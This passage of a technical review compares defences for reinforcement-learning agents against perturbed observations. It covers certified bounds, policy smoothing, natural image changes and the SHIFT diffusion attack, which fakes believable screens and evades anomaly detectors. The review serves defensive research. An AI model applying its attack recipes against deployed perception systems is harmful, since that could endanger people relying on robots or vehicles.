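The authors' own methods came first in both papers, so how they chose which agents to report matters. They screened agents by nominal return, tested the remaining ones with a few attackers, ran the full set of attacks on those that passed, and reported the best. Zhang and colleagues instead reported the median agent for each method. Choosing the best agent favours methods with more settings to try, and the appendix lists at least 135 combinations for Advis and at most 72 for SA-Reg. This does not show that selection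 explains Advis's lead, but another group should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on the ranking.

Additional tests partly support Advis, though only against SA-Reg and RADIAL. With A3C in place of PPO, Advis scored 2,170 on Walker2d under Robust Sarsa, compared with 1,726 for RADIAL and 714 for SA-Reg. On Hopper, all three scored between 955 and 996, well within the variation between episodes. Advis also led at every budget tested, but when the Hopper budget rose from 0.075 to 0.1, its lead over SA-Reg shrank from 250 points to 37. On Swimmer, a fourth task, Advis scored 78 and SA-Reg scored 74.

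All of these policies are small and take few inputs. This probably favours robust learning, since convex relaxation gives tighter bounds on a two-layer network than on a deep one. It may also favour SA-RL over PA-AD, both as an attack and as a training opponent. The September papers leave out Ant, whose 111 inputs make it the hardest of the usual tasks for a learned adversary. Earlier results on Ant are inconclusive. Li and colleagues measured worst returns of 2,355 for SA-PPO, 2,364 for RADIAL and 1,830 for WocaR-RL. In tests by Nakanishi and colleagues, PPO with SA-Reg alone did better than PA-ATLA with SA-Reg.

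### An independent benchmark

Chen, Hu and colleagues published a broader comparison, *RobustRLlib*, in October 2026. They collected 17 robust algorithms in one library and tested them under 273 disturbances, including sensor noise, altered physics and delays. They trained most algorithms with five random seeds and ran 20 episodes per condition. The observation disturbances include an adversary that searches at each step for a harmful perturbation within the budget.

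ATLA with memory and SA-Reg did best of all the methods under disturbed observations, and also under disturbed actions, which it had not trained for. A SAC agent trained with randomly varied physical parameters did best under altered dynamics and delayed actions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the disturbance a method was designed for doesn't fully predict where it will do well.

This result favours ATLA and comes from a group that did not design it. However, ATLA trained for its original 5 million steps in the benchmark, while the other PPO methods trained for 2 million. The benchmark also leaves out RADIAL, WocaR-RL and PPO with only the SA-Reg penalty, so it can't separate the contribution of adversarial training from that of SA-Reg. Chen and colleagues also did not tune learned attackers against each agent, and the September papers found the largest collapses under such attackers.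 Neither group has tested the two families directly, which would require running this version of ATLA and the combined robust learning methods against the same tuned attackers.

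## Certificates, and attacks outside the assumed perturbation set

Even testing an agent against 2,328 attackers cannot prove it safe, because a stronger attacker may exist. A certificate is a proven lower limit on performance that holds for every attack within a stated perturbation set, however well or badly the test attackers were tuned. It doesn't cover attacks outside that set.

### A lower limit on each action's value

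Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start from an ordinary DQN that has finished training and change only how it picks actions. Their method, CARRL, assumes that the true state lies within ε of the observation. For each action, it uses convex relaxation to compute a lower limit on the network's Q-value over all of those states. The agent then takes the action with the highest lower limit:

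argmax over a, of Q_low(ŝ, a)

The budget ε can differ between inputs, since a robot's position and its joint torques have different units.

For example, suppose a robot observes a pedestrian 0.8 metres to the side of its path, and the reading may be wrong by 0.2 metres. The true distance x is then between 0.6 and 1.0. Let the network's values for two actions be

Q(straight) = 0.9 − 2 ReLU(0.9 − x)

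Q(swerve) = 0.6 − 0.25 ReLU(1 − x)

| Action | Value at the observed distance | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Swerve | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

An ordinary DQN goes straight because 0.70 is more than 0.55. CARRL swerves because 0.50 is more than 0.30.

Everett, Lütjens and How (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a certificate for the quality of the chosen action. In the example, swerving is worth at least 0.5 and no action is worth more than 0.9, so the robot gives up at most 0.4 compared with the best action for the true state. (The largest loss that can actually occur is 0.325, when x is 0.9.)

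The limits in this example are exact, but in a real network they are looser, by amounts that vary between actions. If the relaxation gave 0.2 for swerving instead of 0.5, CARRL would go straight, even though swerving has the better worst case. The certificate would still be valid, but it would guarantee only that the loss is at most 0.6.

Lütjens and colleagues tested CARRL in a simulation where a robot moves at one metre per second and picks one of 11 headings to avoid another agent. Their attack used FGSM to falsify the other agent's position so that the robot would choose the action with the lowest value. The ordinary DQN collided more often as the attack grew stronger, and CARRL reduced the number of collisions. Everett and colleagues later also obtained improvements on Atari Pong.

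CARRL's bounds apply to the network's estimates of action values, which may be wrong. Lütjens and colleagues assume that training has found the optimal action values, Q*. Even then, Q* is defined for an agent that sees the true state from the next step onwards, so the certificate doesn't cover an attack that continues past the current step.

Computing exact limits is too slow for a robot in motion. The relaxation that CARRL builds on runs 33 to 14,000 times faster than exact methods on small networks, but Everett and colleagues still put the time to check one image on a digit classifier at just under 200 milliseconds. An Atari agent that acts 15 times a second has only about 67 milliseconds for each action.

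### Certified actions and certified returns

Other certificates guarantee that the agent's action will not change. SortRL provides one whenever the margin between its two best scores exceeds 2ε. CROP, which Fan Wu and colleagues published in 2022, provides one for ordinary Q-networks by averaging their Q-values over observations with added Gaussian noise. If q₁ and q₂ are the two highest averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the action can't change within a distance of

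(σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and distance is the square root of the sum of squared changes. With q₁ = 0.8, q₂ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the safe distance is 0.042.

A certified action is a much weaker guarantee than a certified return. Suppose an agent's actions are certified in 99% of the states it visits during a 1,000-step episode without an attack. An adversary may still be able to change ten actions, and the first change may lead the agent to states where no certificate has been computed. However, the return can be safe even if an adversary can change many actions, since many errors are harmless.

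Certified actions guarantee the return only if they cover every state that the agent could reach under attack. Where they don't, one of CROP's methods lists the actions an attack could induce and traces the path that follows from each. This gives a guaranteed lower limit on the return, but two possible actions at each of 20 steps produce about a million paths.

### Policy smoothing

Policy smoothing, which Kumar, Levine and Feizi introduced in 2021, certifies the total reward directly. The agent adds its own Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every observation before acting on it. The adversary can't predict this noise. If the adversary shifts an observation by much less than σ, the noisy input looks almost the same to the agent as it would without the attack, so its behaviour can't change much on average.

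The attack budget covers the whole episode. It is the square root of the sum of squared changes to every input at every step, and the adversary can adapt how it spends this budget as the episode unfolds. According to *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, Kumar, Levine and Feizi show that they can reduce any such adversary to one that spends everything on a single input at the first step. The certificate then takes a simple form. If a fraction p of noisy episodes reach some target return without an attack, the fraction that reach it under attack is at least

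Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ )

For example, if 95% of episodes reach the target return without an attack, at least 74% still do when the attacker's total budget is σ. The guarantee falls to 36% at 2σ and 9% at 3σ. Repeating the calculation for many targets gives a lower bound on the average return.

This certificate needs no analysis of the network, so it works for networks of any size. It requires many test episodes, and it applies only to the noisy agent in the environment where those episodes took place. More noise makes the guarantee fall more slowly as the attack gets stronger, but it also makes the task harder.

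The budgets the certificate can cover are small compared with those in most attack experiments. Changing all four CartPole inputs by 0.05 for 500 steps uses a total budget of 0.05 × √2,000, or about 2.2. A useful guarantee against that attack would require noise of similar size, which is more than ten times the angle, in radians, at which the pole counts as fallen.

### Certificates for a risk-averse objective

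An average can hide occasional disasters, so *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* certifies a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes:

(1/β) ln E[ exp(βR) ], with β < 0

Suppose an agent earns 10 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest. Its average return is 9, but this measure gives 7.5 at β = −0.2 and 3.8 at β = −0.6.

The method builds on ReCePS, a 2024 framework by Mu and colleagues for certifying average returns. Both use the distribution over whole episodes. They replace the set of distributions an attack could produce with a larger set, containing every distribution within a certain divergence of the unattacked one. Finding the worst distribution in this larger set is a convex problem with only two unknowns, so a standard solver can handle it. The resulting lower bound is valid but pessimistic, because the larger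 set also contains distributions that no attack could produce.

The certificate holds only if the agent smooths its observations with Gaussian noise and the adversary has a total budget for the episode. The theory doesn't cover the usual box-shaped perturbation set. The limit is estimated from sampled episodes, so it holds with only 99% confidence. With 1,000 episodes, the allowance for sampling error is about 5% of the range of the quantity being averaged.

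The derivation also assumes that the adversary perturbs only the first observation. The paper argues that an early error affects everything that follows, but that alone doesn't rule out a more harmful attack later. The reduction by Kumar, Levine and Feizi is a better justification because it covers attacks at any step for this kind of noise and budget.

The paper plots the certified limits but doesn't attack the agents, so it is unclear how far the limits lie below the returns that real attacks would leave. Its formulas suggest that the gap could be large. When the budget is the sum of absolute changes, the larger set allows a share 2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1 of the probability to move to the worst outcomes. With the paper's noise levels, this gives:

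| Task | Noise (σ) | Share at ε = 0.2 | Share at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 0.05 | 95% | 100% |
| CartPole | 0.2 | 38% | 99% |
| Machine replacement | 0.5 | 16% | 68% |

The experiments cover budgets up to 1, and for most of that range the Lunar Lander certificate assumes that nearly every episode could become one of the worst.

Risk-averse training generally raised the certified limits, especially at large budgets. The larger effect there is expected from the table, since the limit at large budgets depends mostly on the worst outcomes, which risk-averse training is designed to improve. On Lunar Lander, the limits rose as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8 because the agent became too cautious.

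The machine replacement task shows how caution can help. Maintenance costs 2 and a breakdown costs 5. A risk-averse agent repairs the machine earlier, so if a false reading delays the repair by a step, the machine will probably still be working.

### Natural-looking changes to the image

All of these guarantees, and most of the measured results for the two families, concern changes that are small in a specific mathematical sense. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) instead tested Atari agents on ordinary image changes: altered brightness and contrast, compression artefacts, blur, a slight rotation, a shift of a pixel or two, and a small perspective change. The attacker needs no access to the policy and applies the same change to every frame.

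Such changes can look minor and still fall far outside the usual perturbation set. If a white object on a black background moves by one pixel, the pixels at its edges change by the full 255 grey levels. Korkmaz therefore measured similarity by comparing a neural network's internal representations of the images, a method that matches human judgements fairly well. By this measure, a change of perspective in Pong altered the image far less than a standard adversarial perturbation (0.014 against 0.613). Both made the ordinary agent lose almost every point.

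Korkmaz then compared ordinary double DQN agents with agents trained by SA-DQN and RADIAL. (The paper calls both defences adversarial training, but both are robust learning methods.) An impact of 1 means that the agent's score fell to the game's minimum, and 0 means that it didn't fall at all:

| Change | BankHeist: ordinary | SA-DQN | RADIAL | Pong: ordinary | SA-DQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
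| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perspective | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shift | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Robust learning gave almost no protection, except that SA-DQN withstood blur on BankHeist. Korkmaz also concludes that robust training makes agents more fragile than ordinary training does. The evidence for this is a second experiment that varied the strength of each change. Increasing the brightness by between 3.1 and 20 ruined the robustly trained agent's performance but barely affected the ordinary agent's. The table can't support the conclusion, because nearly every agent collapsed at the strengths it covers.

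The same kind of perturbation set can cover brightness changes. If pixels run from 0 to 255, as Korkmaz's settings imply, raising each of them by 3.1 is well within a box of 4/255. The robust agents had probably trained for 1/255, so they may have failed because their perturbation budget was too small. The failure is still serious, since the ordinary agent did not fail.

Korkmaz's explanation is that adversarial perturbations mostly add fine detail to an image, so training against them may leave an agent more sensitive to coarser changes, such as changes in brightness. Korkmaz argues that researchers should define robustness more broadly and test for it with a wider range of changes, but proposes no new defence.

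A later retest contradicts the claim that ordinary agents are generally more robust. In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the designers of PA-AD, applied four of the changes to ordinary DQN, SA-DQN and DMBP. DMBP is a defence that tries to reconstruct the true screen with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step.

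| Change | Pong: DQN | SA-DQN | DMBP | Freeway: DQN | SA-DQN | DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 | 23 | 25 | 27.2 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 20 | 18 | 27 | 33.2 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | −18 | 14.6 | 26.6 | 21 | 27.6 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | −21 | −21 | 17.8 | 26 | 24 | 27.2 |

SA-DQN did at least as well as ordinary DQN in six of the eight comparisons, though it still lost most of its points on Pong. DMBP did best throughout, even though its diffusion model was trained only on unaltered screens. After further training on randomly rotated and shifted screens, DMBP also scored 20 on Pong with a rotation of 3 degrees. Such training is a practical remedy for changes that a designer can anticipate.

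### Changing what an image means

Rotating a Pong screen leaves the ball in the same place relative to the paddles. Sun and colleagues wanted an attack that changes the facts the agent needs, such as the position of the ball, while keeping the screen believable. Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model that has learned from ordinary play to generate the next screen from the four previous screens and actions. To create a false screen, it combines three influences:

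1. The recent history steers the diffusion model towards a plausible next screen.
2. A gradient steers the screen towards one that lowers Q(s, π(ŝ)), the value in the true state of the action that the false screen would induce.
3. A second network, which reconstructs ordinary screens well and strange ones badly, provides another gradient that keeps the result realistic.

SHIFT-O gives the diffusion model the true history. In a driving simulator, it removed pedestrians from a crossing and left the rest of the scene unchanged. SHIFT-I instead gives the diffusion model the false screens the agent has already seen, so the agent sees an imaginary sequence of events. The car appears to have passed the crossing when it hasn't reached it.

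The attacker needs the true state, the agent's policy and its value function. It also needs a separate diffusion model for each environment, but can use that model against any agent. Generating a false screen takes about 0.2 seconds, ten times as long as PGD.

Sun and colleagues tested three robust learning methods and two defences that use diffusion models. DP-DQN combines such a model with pessimistic Q-learning. The table shows scores under SHIFT-O and then SHIFT-I, with an attack at every step:

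| Agent | Pong | Freeway | AirSim driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, no attack | 21 | 34.1 | 40.3 |
| DQN | −21 / −21 | 1.2 / 12.2 | 9.8 / 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21 / −20.8 | 19.4 / 19.4 | 5.4 / 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21 / −21 | 20.2 / 20.2 | 5.2 / 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 / −21 | 10.2 / 15.0 | 0.9 / 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 / −21 | 21.8 / 10.6 | 18.8 / 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 / −20.6 | 22.0 / 19.2 | 20.8 / 6.2 |

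On Pong and in the driving simulator, the robust learning methods did no better than an undefended DQN. They did better on Freeway, but their score of about 20 is less impressive than it looks, because one version of RADIAL earned 21.75 there after it had apparently stopped responding to the screen. The driving scores are also hard to interpret, because Sun and colleagues report an unattacked score only for the undefended DQN. The robust agents may have been worse drivers even without an attack.

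SHIFT remained effective when it attacked only the quarter of steps that mattered most. Under SHIFT-O, SA-DQN still lost at Pong by an average of 20.8 points, and DMBP by 9.8. But on Doom, most agents still scored 55 or more under these less frequent attacks, compared with 75.4 for an unattacked DQN.

SHIFT-O's false screens can be closer to the true ones than those of an ordinary attack. On Freeway, their structural similarity to the true screens averaged 0.9990, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.9972 for PGD with a budget of 1/255. SHIFT-O can alter only one car, whereas PGD slightly alters most of the screen. Huang and colleagues' attack produced an early, accidental example of this kind of localized change when it drew a fake ball in Pong.

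SHIFT was also hard to detect automatically. Two detectors that look for unusual jumps between consecutive Freeway screens caught PGD at 15/255 but neither version of SHIFT. A classifier that recognised 98% of ordinary diffusion-generated Pong screens recognised less than 4% of SHIFT's.

Sun and colleagues argue that existing attacks achieve only two of three aims: changing the meaning of the image, fitting the history, and staying close to the true state. SHIFT-O makes objects vanish or appear abruptly, which an agent with a good memory might notice. SHIFT-I avoids these abrupt changes, but seeing the true state once would expose it. Sun and colleagues call for new defences but do not propose one.

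Smoothing the network's outputs is unlikely to work, because driving on is the right response to a screen that convincingly shows an empty crossing. The three-state world posed the same problem. An agent can only compare the screen with its memory or another sensor, or drive cautiously whatever it sees.

### Changing the environment

In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025), the adversary rearranges objects before the episode begins, and the agent sees the new arrangement correctly. The test environment is Overcooked, a game in which two characters make and serve soup. One policy controls both characters. The adversary may make up to three changes, each of which puts an onion or a dish on an empty counter or onions in an empty pot. All of these changes could happen in normal play.

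Wang and Liu choose the changes by recording ordinary episodes and using gradients to estimate which objects would most reduce the probability of the agent's usual actions. They skip arrangements the agent has often seen, because unfamiliar ones do more damage.

Their defence, Boosted Adversarial Training (BAT), first uses supervised learning to teach the agent to act in altered kitchens roughly as it did in the original one. Without this step, an agent that fails completely would receive no rewards to learn from. The agent then trains by reinforcement learning, starting from a mixture of original, random and adversarial arrangements.

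Wang and Liu compared BAT with RADIAL, chosen to represent existing defences, and with ordinary training from varied starting arrangements. The following scores are averages over six kitchens:

| Method | Original kitchen | Random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO with extra training | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| RADIAL | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Varied starts | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| BAT | 418 | 249 | 164 |

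RADIAL helped a little under attack but lowered the score in the original kitchen by a third. Varying the starting arrangement during training helped far more and barely lowered that score. The ordinary agent also collapsed under random changes, which suggests that its main problem was a lack of variety in training. An agent that has never seen an onion on a counter may fail when it encounters one, whether or not an attacker put it there.

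BAT did best, but it trained on the kind of attack used to test it, so this result doesn't show that it would withstand an unfamiliar one. Wang and Liu also tested only in a simple two-dimensional game.

### Does either family transfer better?

The data don't allow a fair comparison between robust learning and adversarial training. Korkmaz tested only robust learning. Apart from their own method, Wang and Liu did the same. Sun and colleagues left out adversarial training with learned adversaries because it takes too much computation on images. They note that two recent methods of this kind each took more than 20 hours to train even on simulated robots.

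The best evidence for adversarial training is that ATLA also did well under disturbed actions in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, but those agents used the SA-Reg penalty as well.

Robust learning stabilises decisions only within its chosen perturbation set, so there is no particular reason to expect stability outside it. Adversarial training may help more there, because an agent that practises recovering from mistakes may also recover from mistakes with other causes, and memory may help it notice an object that vanishes. But adversarial training can also overfit to the kind of attack used in training, as agents trained with a single adversary did in the experiments by Vinitsky and colleagues.

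These image experiments all used low-resolution input. Even in the driving simulator, Sun and colleagues reduced the camera view to 84 × 84 greyscale pixels. The results therefore provide no direct evidence about large vision-based policies or vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements.

Certificates are likely to be harder to obtain at that scale. Convex relaxations usually become looser with every layer. Smoothing works with any network, but it would need much more noise to keep the same guarantee on larger inputs. Changing every input value by 1/255 uses an ℓ2 budget of 0.33 per step on an 84 × 84 grey screen and 1.5 on a 224 × 224 colour image.

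### Should a defence answer only for its stated threat?

Defenders of these methods can reply that none of the three studies tested them against the threats they were designed for. Wang and Liu point out that earlier defences assumed different threats. The SA-DQN paper never claimed that the method would handle a rotated screen. A certificate can only be proved for a stated threat, and one for changes of up to 1/255 remains true whatever happens at 4/255.

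This is a good reply to the charge that the original results were wrong, but it is less convincing as a reason to use these defences in practice. The box was meant to represent changes too small for a person to notice, and Korkmaz's experiments show that it leaves out many of them. The defence may therefore not help when, for example, a camera is tilted.

The reply also doesn't justify side effects. If robust training makes an agent more sensitive to brightness, as one of Korkmaz's experiments suggests, the engineer would lose protection against a common disturbance to gain protection against a rare one, and tests within the stated perturbation set would not reveal the loss. It makes sense to judge a paper's claims by its stated threat, but anyone choosing a defence should also compare the defended agent with an ordinary one under the disturbances expected in use.
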